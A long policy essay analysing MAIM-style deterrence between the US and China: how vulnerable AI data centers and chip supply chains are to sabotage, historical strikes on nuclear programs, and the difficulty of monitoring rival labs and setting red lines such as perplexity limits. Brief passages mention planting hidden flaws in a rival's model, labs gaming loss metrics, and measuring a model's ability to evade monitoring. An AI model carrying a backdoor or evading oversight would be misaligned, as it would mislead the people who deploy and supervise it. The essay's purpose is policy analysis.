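Mazarr thinks the threat fails because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it difficult to attack effectively. He writes that crippling it with bombs or missiles would take more than a few small strikes that kill hardly anyone. The possible targets he lists include data centers, laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who work on them.

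A long list of targets can also help the attacker. Mueller warns that defending most of an AI sector may achieve little, because an adversary can pick whatever remains unprotected. Whether this works depends on whether the targets can replace one another or the project needs all of them. If ten data centers can do the same work, an attacker has to disable nearly all of them. But if a project needs a data center, a power supply and a steady flow of new chips, losing any one of these will delay it.

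Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the vulnerable parts of an AI project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile, they write, that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow the project.

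Mazarr's point about weapons is strongest for China. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a strike that Washington would recognize as non-nuclear, so even a conventional attack on Texas could look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States has bombers that can carry conventional weapons across the world, and it used them against Iran in June 2025, after Israel had spent more than a week wrecking Iran's air defenses. Bombers sent against China would face intact air defenses.

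### How concentrated AI computing is

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements. In November 2026, it covered 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing hardware. Texas had 14 of the sites, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. The five largest sites by power, one of them in Malaysia, accounted for about 26 percent of that capacity. If the other 91 were all the same size, about 35 sites would hold half of the capacity. Because their sizes vary, the real number must be lower.

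An attacker could therefore destroy half of this capacity by hitting a few dozen targets, far fewer than the hundreds Mazarr has in mind. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it covered in September held only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, so an attack on all of them would leave the rest intact.

The largest American sites are also similar enough in capacity that one could replace another. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity, along with the figure for Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest in China.

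| Site | Location | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 100% |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 1,019,000 | 92% |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 818,000 | 74% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 769,000 | 69% |
| Google Pryor (North) | Oklahoma | 637,000 | 57% |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 7% |

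If a saboteur disabled Colossus 2, Abilene would still provide 92 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The two sites serve competing companies, and moving a project from one to the other would take time and probably a government order. A president who believed the country was in a race for superintelligence could give that order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that a site can run many jobs in parallel instead of a single training run, so Abilene would also have room for the work.

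Rapid growth makes any loss easier to recover from. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled about every ten. If a country's total AI computing doubles every ten months and keeps doing so after an attack, losing a fraction *f* of it sets the country back 10 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) months. Losing one-quarter causes a delay of about four months, losing one-third about six, and losing half ten. If chip factories kept delivering on the old schedule, the country that lost a third would return to its previous level in about four months.

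By this estimate, Delaney's six-month delay requires an attacker to destroy about a third of a country's AI computing, more than its few largest sites contain. But the estimate is much too low if the attacker can also stop new chips from arriving. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about supply chains is therefore more important than their point about exposed buildings. An interruption to Taiwan's chip supply could hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, since export controls have already pushed Chinese companies toward Huawei's chips. It would also be an international crisis rather than a limited act of sabotage.

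### The Chinese targets

China has much less computing power for an American saboteur to destroy. In April 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and China had about 15 percent. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, searched China's main computing hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. These sites are at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Wuhu, in eastern China. Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

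China's low total capacity does not make its AI easy to stop. A Chinese project as large as Colossus 2 would need about 14 campuses the size of Horinger, so losing one would remove only about 7 percent of its capacity. China also builds quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under a year. Horinger took longer. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025.

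Everlyn and colleagues, whose firm sells data about the industry, count more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds in China. Few of these could replace a wrecked AI campus at short notice. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, according to Cottier and Bye, so they need far more cooling than an ordinary data center has. Cottier and Bye used this difference to infer from satellite images that one zone at Horinger probably contained no powerful AI chips.

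Some of China's computing is outside China. Chinese technology companies already rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who expect the companies to be leasing close to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity abroad by 2029. The United States could cut off many of the rented chips with a regulation, but it would have to know who was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing even the existing policies requires a "Know Your Customer" scheme, or a similar one, in which providers verify their customers' identities. Bombing a leased building in a third country would mean attacking a state that has no part in the dispute.

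Companies are also concentrating more of their computing in a few places. The state-run Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes a new campus at Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and reports that the AI company DeepSeek may build there too. The largest American plan, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, would reach about 2.3 gigawatts of computing hardware in 2028. If frontier training moves to a few campuses of this size, the defenders' argument will grow stronger, although the older sites will remain as a reserve.

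### Doubt as a weapon

Sabotage might work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its own AI for the sensitive military work that a decisive strategic advantage would have to come from.

Fearon describes a similar effect in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. When hackers may have penetrated a military's systems, its commanders cannot tell whether the enemy caused a failure or they did, and they lose confidence in any complicated operation. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace if both sides suffered from it about equally. A government planning to hit dozens of data centers at once would have the same doubt, since its own weapons and communications might be compromised.

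This answers part of the argument about numbers, because copies of a corrupted model are corrupted wherever they run. But doubt slows some uses of AI much more than others. A general may refuse to let a suspect model choose targets, while the company that trained it keeps using it to write code and design its successor, which is the work MAIM's supporters most want to stop. False claims of tampering would also become less convincing with repetition, especially if American engineers could retrain from an earlier copy and compare the results. Fearon raises the possibility that AGI could find every flaw an adversary had planted, though he does not know whether that is realistic. If it is, the threat of sabotage would weaken as the leader approached superintelligence.

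### Three attacks on nuclear programs

States have tried several times to stop a rival's dangerous technology by force. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the attack ended that route to a bomb. But the attack may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb at all, because the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Saddam Hussein responded with a secret uranium enrichment program, which grew from a few hundred people to several thousand and may have been only a few years from a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq's effort had been drifting and that the strike made it a determined one.

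Iraq was at war with Iran in 1981 and did not strike back at Israel. Ten years later it fired about 40 missiles at Israel, some toward Israel's own reactor, but by then it was fighting an American-led coalition and had other reasons to attack.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium-enriching machines called centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. The worm made the centrifuges fail while the operators' instruments showed nothing unusual, and it probably ruined about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Some American officials thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts have tended to estimate a shorter delay, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran also invested heavily in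 its own hackers. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted the websites of major American banks, and for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses and leading nuclear scientists, and on June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon soon said one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and it continued digging at a deeper site near Natanz. In retaliation during the fighting, Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and gave advance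 warning before striking an American air base in Qatar.

In all three cases the attacker did real damage, and the target then moved its work somewhere harder to find or hit. An AI project would have more trouble doing that, because the largest AI campuses draw as much power as a city, whereas a centrifuge plant uses little electricity and can fit inside a mountain. But the United States has dozens of large AI sites and companies that can build more in under two years, while Iraq had one such reactor and no way to replace it.

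The value of a delay also depends on how fast the technology is moving. Two years made little difference to an Iranian program that had been running for decades. In AI, a delay that long could be enough for a trailing rival to take the lead, so a saboteur might settle for much less physical damage. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so their responses are a poor guide to what the United States or China would do.

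### Data centers under fire

The best evidence about data centers themselves comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports a broader belief that nobody had deliberately attacked any data center from the air before.

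That broader claim is doubtful. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its invasion. Ukraine kept its government running by moving its data to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe.

The Gulf attacks had large effects for their size. According to Kahn, they interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the Gulf. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones," separate groups of data centers that are supposed to back one another up, and the strikes knocked out two of the three in the Emirates. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of those zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East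 Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

Sam Winter-Levy, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, remarked that a data center can go offline without anyone hitting its servers, because it depends on exposed equipment outside the building. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that data centers are fragile. The spare capacity that protects a cloud service against a fire or a power failure may not protect it against an enemy who can strike several buildings on the same day.

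Iran's attacks on Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf are weaker evidence that sabotage could stop an AI project. The facilities served regional cloud customers and were not training a frontier model. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to investigate the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military does run some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, but it is not known whether the attacks affected any of it. Amazon went on with its $220 billion infrastructure plans for the year. Iran was also already at war and the targets were just across the Gulf, so it was not restrained by distance or the fear of starting a war, as China would be.

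The attacks led others to adapt, as attacks had in Iraq and Iran. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon advised its customers to move elsewhere and that the Emirates were considering underground data centers. If the Emirates can build these at a useful scale, one of Hendrycks and Khoja's main reasons for thinking AI is vulnerable will look weaker.

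### Small attacks and large ones

Sabotage that a government can deny usually does limited damage. Mueller makes this point about AI, and it was also true of Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 1979, two years before the air raid, unknown saboteurs (most accounts blame Israel) blew up parts of the reactor awaiting shipment in France. The explosion delayed Iraq's project by some months. Israel then bombed the reactor in a raid it could not hide and did not try to hide.

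Small attacks on an AI project would have to be very frequent to matter. If they waste 5 percent of the working time on a 12-month project, it finishes about 19 days late. To delay it by six months, they would have to waste a third of all the time spent on it. States may still try despite the poor odds because, as Mueller notes, some ways of attacking AI cost very little. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right, since low-level sabotage could become routine, as Hendrycks expects, without stopping anyone, as the RAND paper predicts.

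Delaney ranks China's options from cyberattacks up to nuclear weapons and thinks the larger attacks are much less likely. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and set AI back by years. China would not need to hit hundreds of separate targets this way, but it would have to use nuclear weapons, which is Mazarr's point. A conventional attack on the 30 or so largest American sites would still be an open assault on the territory of a nuclear power.

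Stuxnet is the best evidence for something in between. If the higher estimates are right, it delayed Iran about as long as the bombing of 2025 did, without starting a war. Its target was one plant full of nearly identical machines, run by people who did not yet suspect an attack. AI data centers also contain many identical chips and often share software, so a single weakness could affect many sites at once. But American AI companies already expect foreign hackers, and they do not all use the same chips. Google and Amazon, for example, each use chips of their own design.

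Secrecy also weakens deterrence. While Stuxnet remained hidden, Iranian engineers could blame their failures on bad parts, so the damage slowed them without warning their government. MAIM's escalation ladder requires the rival to recognize sabotage as a warning. Once it does, its engineers know to look for the vulnerability the saboteur used, and the saboteur must find another before the project makes up the lost time.

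## Whether a state could tell when to act

If an attack will stop working once the victim finds the weakness it exploits, a state has to choose carefully when to use it. The state must be able to see what its rival has built and know which developments call for a response. A government could do either without the other. Spies with a complete copy of an American laboratory's records might still disagree about whether its work had become dangerous. Even if a treaty defined the danger exactly, governments would still need a way to see what was happening inside the laboratory.

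### What outsiders can see

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold considers MAIM a necessary starting point but thinks poor observation could ruin it in two ways. A government could mistake ordinary AI work for a bid for dominance and attack it, or miss a real bid until it was too late to respond.

Arnold notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave no full list of things to watch, though they emphasized computing power, chips and data centers and also mentioned what AI developers' scientists are doing. The physical signs can mislead in both directions. If American analysts saw China stockpiling high-end chips, they might conclude that its laboratories were surging ahead when the government was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge that a large data center may run nothing more dangerous than consumer chatbots. A developer with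 few chips could still be making real progress, because a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data can make up for missing hardware.

Arnold's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than the best American models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But the episode is stronger evidence that officials weren't paying attention than that such progress is hard to detect. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 two months earlier and had published a report on its underlying model in December. R1 was also only about as capable as o1, a model OpenAI had announced the previous September, so nobody lost anything decisive by noticing late. A company secretly trying to gain dominance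 would presumably not publish such reports.

Data centers are easier to find than algorithms, but their capacity and use can still be hard to determine. The high end of Cottier and Bye's estimate of the computing capacity at Horinger was almost four times the low end, and an American analyst could not tell from either figure whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

Arnold also worries that if progress comes in rapid spurts, a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence services understood what had happened. A government that saw signs of a breakthrough might attack without waiting for better information, and its rival, expecting this, might strike first.

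China can probably monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and several more work in allied European countries, but Arnold calls security at even the largest of them shockingly lax. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance, although many Chinese companies release their models openly. This imbalance does less harm to MAIM while the United States leads, because China's view of American projects then matters most. American analysts are more likely to misjudge whether China has a hidden project.

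Better spying could be mistaken for theft. An agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal some of its research, so the victim can't know whether the spy came to check on the project or to copy it. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. American companies have the opposite incentive because promoting AGI's potential encourages investment, as Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Chinese analysts would therefore have to discount American companies' claims, and American analysts would have to look for progress that China was hiding.

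Arnold recommends tracking many more indicators, including algorithms, architectures, data methods, talent and energy, and setting clear thresholds for action. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could drive states to attack early or by mistake. They blame the AI race rather than MAIM for this risk, and point to remedies such as AI-assisted inspections. Arnold objects that the AI tools for such inspections do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Rivals would also have to let the inspectors in.

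### Why inspections are difficult

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and are so widespread that nobody could verify a limit without seeing a country's secrets. Software that optimizes a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Nuclear inspections avoided this problem because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an International Atomic Energy Agency inspector who visited a power plant learned little about the host country's conventional forces. An inspector checking a frontier AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it, which is the same information a spy would want.

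Something similar happened under much friendlier conditions in late 2026, when Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR's staff at least saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the public version, which is access a Chinese inspector could hardly expect.

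Vaynman and Volpe think the drawbacks of openness will inevitably outweigh the benefits for foundation models. That may be too strong. In November 2026 OpenAI published previously private measurements of its models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A company may accept that disadvantage when it releases a few summary figures and still refuse to show anyone its code.

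Vaynman and Volpe study the distinction between military and civilian AI, but under MAIM a state watching for a bid for dominance has to tell an intelligence recursion from ordinary research. A software company that automated its research to make better products would alarm a rival government even if it had no military customers, while an army that used an old model to plan truck routes would not.

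Vaynman and Volpe observe that governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, where they could better survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground, so an observer could distinguish the two. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies do something similar for AI by requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware in military systems. This would be of limited use for MAIM because such markers would not reveal what a commercial laboratory is researching. A similar rule might confine automated research to registered data centers, but checking that no unregistered research is taking place is much harder than checking a weapon for a watermark.

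They also state in a footnote that a cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries. MAIM assumes the opposite. If its proponents are right about the danger, each cartel member would have a strong reason to cheat.

Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic than Arnold about visibility. They assume that breakthroughs toward AGI will be fairly visible because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. This assumption was reasonable for finished products in 2025, but it is weaker for research inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the world cannot see what goes on there. Anthropic, which has an interest in being seen as open, plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A rival government relying on such arrangements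 would see only what the company chose to show.

### The ambiguous period before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this kind of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She calls the period before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone," when governments know that something transformative may be coming but can't tell what their rivals have or intend, or where those rivals would draw the line.

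Kreps's argument relies on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, because each side then assumes the worst and may strike before it falls behind. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI is harder to judge than nuclear forces were, because missiles can be counted, while much of the progress in AI is in private code, datasets and computing clusters.

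Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly and openly would be safer than spending decades approaching it amid uncertainty. She suggests that AGI could then help prevent crises by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. MAIM's supporters want almost the reverse. If sabotage kept delaying the leading project, both countries would spend longer in the period when Kreps expects the most miscalculation. The supporters could answer that the inspections and regular talks they propose would make this period less ambiguous. That answer is stronger if governments agree to the inspections first.

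Kreps's own proposal needs openness just as much. She assumes that governments can observe signs such as test results and the scale of training, and she suggests confirming them by auditing hardware and measuring energy use. Without such evidence, faster progress would give analysts less time to work out what they were seeing. She also concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its work while its rival hides could fall behind. In 2025 she estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which is longer than many people now expect. If it came sooner, the ambiguous period would be shorter, as she wants, but there would also be less time to build the openness her argument assumes.

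### A worked example of false alarms

Even accurate intelligence can mislead when what analysts are looking for is rare. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews 1,000 AI projects over the years, of which 5 percent are real bids for dominance. Its analysts raise an alarm for 90 percent of the real bids and 20 percent of the harmless projects.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bid for dominance | 45 | 5 | 50 |
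| Harmless project | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Of the 235 alarms, 45 are correct, or about 19 percent. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about four times out of five and face any retaliation that followed. An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a real bid from 5 percent to 19 percent. But for half its alarms to be correct, the agency would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20 percent to less than 5 percent.

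Repeated checks make a false alarm about a harmless project more likely. If analysts reviewed the same harmless laboratory every month, with an independent 20 percent chance of a mistake each time, they would have about a 93 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Arnold's advice to follow more indicators could have the same effect if any single indicator were enough to trigger an alarm. Ten independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of giving a false signal, would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one.

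More evidence helps when analysts require several signs to agree. In the example, a second alarm from a fully independent source with the same accuracy would raise the probability of a real bid from 19 percent to about 52 percent. But real sources are seldom that independent. For example, satellite images of a new data center and a report of large chip purchases may both concern the same cloud service.

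The assumption that 5 percent of projects are real bids matters as much as the quality of the spying. If 30 percent were real bids, the same analysts' alarms would be right about 66 percent of the time. MAIM's defenders could fairly say that the share would rise as AI approached superintelligence, making alarms more trustworthy when they mattered most. But a government would act on its analysts' estimate of that share, and a frightened government may set the estimate too high.

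A leader might also decide to attack when an alarm has only a 19 percent chance of being real. With 190 false alarms for every 45 true ones, attacking is the better choice for anyone who thinks that missing a real bid is more than about 4.2 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A leader who believes that national survival is at stake could easily think so. Better satellites alone can't settle the argument over observation, because leaders will accept weaker evidence the more terrible a rival's superintelligence seems.

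The escalation ladder gives a leader who is unsure of the threat options besides attacking or waiting. A one-in-five suspicion could justify more spying or a demand for an explanation, but it would be a poor reason to fire missiles. This only works if the danger develops slowly enough for the leader to reassess it.

### No obvious line to cross

The example treats every project as either a bid for dominance or harmless. In practice someone would have to tell the two apart, and the RAND critics see no obvious place to draw the line. Mazarr quotes their warning that each side would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia." The gradual progress Mazarr forecasts, though reassuring in other ways, would make this problem worse, because no single step would clearly justify an attack.

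A leading state could exploit that. Delaney warns of salami tactics, in which a state approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to provoke a response. Suppose the United States increased the size of its largest training runs by 10 percent a month. Each increase would look much like the one before, but after two years the runs would be almost ten times as large.

The main candidate for a red line is still the start of an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja limit to fully autonomous research, not today's AI-assisted research. Their clear case is a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state designing the next generation without people. Few governments would have trouble recognizing this if it happened openly.

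The cases before that are harder to judge. A company might let AI propose, run and interpret its experiments while keeping one employee to approve each batch. Its research would not be fully autonomous, but it might go nearly as fast. Keeping that employee would let the company avoid crossing a red line drawn at full autonomy, but the leading companies may already have crossed one that includes heavy AI assistance. Delaney calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous" for this reason.

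Anthropic proposes measuring, among other things, the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs, and has published a snapshot of its own figures. But METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. These researchers were trying to measure how much AI was accelerating research at a single, cooperating company. A foreign intelligence service would be trying to measure the same thing with worse access, and might have to advise its government whether to attack.

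Hendrycks prefers to judge specific capabilities instead, but this does not produce a clear line either. When Frazier suggested in the Lawfare interview that superhuman skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered, "It would depend." Without knowing what it would depend on, a laboratory could not be sure how to avoid triggering MAIM.

### Whether a vague line can deter

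Deterrence may not need an exact line beyond which a state will act. Delaney gives the example of a Russian jet or drone entering a NATO country's airspace. Nobody knows exactly what it would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no one would respond. Similarly, doubt about when China would start sabotaging American AI projects could keep the United States from racing at full speed.

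Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a vague threat can deter cyberattacks. American generals have not specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. They also point out that much of the law constrains people even though it relies on undefined words such as "reasonable". But they agree that a threat to attack once a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's behavior.

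A vague line can even be a good defense against salami tactics, because a rival can't tell how far it can go without provoking a response. But in the military examples, both sides can see the act, whether it is a drone's flight or a national blackout, and only the response is in doubt. Under MAIM, the act may be in doubt as well. An American laboratory might not know which of its experiments China considered dangerous, and China might not know which experiments the laboratory was running. The legal comparison has a different weakness. A court can settle what "reasonable" means in a dispute and bind both parties to the result, but under MAIM the state considering sabotage would decide for itself whether its rival had crossed the line.

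Each time the leader took a step and nothing happened, it would have some reason to think that the next step was safe too. If a threatening state kept its line vague for two years, the leader might come to assume that the line was much further out than that state wanted.

Delaney also counters that the saboteur could reveal its line through its actions, since it would probably start with small attacks that showed it was serious and left time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise describe early escalation as a way to tell a rival it has crossed a line when other communication has failed.

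Sabotage is a poor way to communicate which line a laboratory has crossed. If a laboratory enlarged its data center, automated more of its research and signed a contract with the Pentagon in the same month, it could not tell from a ruined training run which of the three China objected to. The two governments would still have to talk, so the most convincing part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is their proposal for continuing dialogue, which would start with a vague line and rely on diplomacy to make it clearer.

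David Abecassis argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. MAIM's proponents expect it to take longer, and say that if it didn't, inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. An earlier line would give states more time, but the further the line is from superintelligence, the more projects will cross it for ordinary commercial reasons, and the more often a state that enforces it will attack something harmless.

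### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, scientists at two leading American companies discussed a measurable limit that AI companies might adopt for themselves. They were not commenting on MAIM, but their exchange is useful evidence about whether a measurable red line between states could exist.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one-tenth, its loss would be about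 2.30 and its perplexity 10. If that probability rose to one-eighth, its loss would fall to about 2.08 and its perplexity to 8.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that laboratories could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in return.

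Perplexity would help fill a gap that Arnold identified by reflecting some of the progress that satellites cannot detect, since better algorithms lower a model's perplexity even if the number of chips stays the same. It is also a continuous number, and two governments could in principle agree on a value, as they once agreed on numbers of missiles.

But Kaplan thinks perplexity leaves out too much. It describes a model after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers, and much of its skill at solving problems comes from that stage. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with an overall capability score. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single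 AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the same problem over a longer period. He noted that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. A foreign government that watched only perplexity would have thought OpenAI was making no progress. Perplexity has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so it might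 have been a better warning in 2026 than in earlier years.

Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A laboratory would be more tempted to do this if a low loss could prompt sabotage by a foreign power than under a voluntary agreement. Even honestly reported losses are hard to compare. Mowshowitz points out that laboratories divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes the loss.

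Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its makers' intentions. That shift would work against Hendrycks and Khoja's aim for red lines, which is to steer rivals away from the most dangerous research methods.

A state would also struggle to obtain a reliable perplexity figure for a rival's model. A company can report its own, but a rival would have little reason to believe it. Spies who stole a model after pretraining could test it on texts of their own choosing instead of trusting a report. However, they would learn only how good the model was before reinforcement learning, and they would learn nothing about the next model until they stole that one too.

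Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others: overall capability after all training, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. The last is closest to the recursion that MAIM's supporters want to deter, and METR's evaluators struggled to interpret it from inside the company. Several measures would be harder to cheat than one. But they could give conflicting results, and the United States and China would have to agree in advance what to do about a project that had crossed one limit but not the others.

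## Whether sabotage would stay limited

Without such an agreement, each government would decide for itself when the other's project had become dangerous, knowing that the other was doing the same. The March 2025 RAND commentary, in a passage Mazarr quotes, warned that this could end in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr considers this MAIM's worst fault, because it would commit both countries to starting a war over ambiguous conditions.

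### How a threat could become a hair trigger

Suppose the United States and China have each promised to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence. Neither knows how close the other is, so both step up their hacking of the other's laboratories. American engineers then find Chinese code in a data center's control system. China may intend to monitor the project or to sabotage it, and the same access would allow either. The American company cuts its outside connections and stops publishing results. Analysts in Beijing can no longer monitor the project, and they think a laboratory starting a sprint to superintelligence would take the same steps. They advise their leaders to act while China still has some access. American officials expect that advice and consider acting first.

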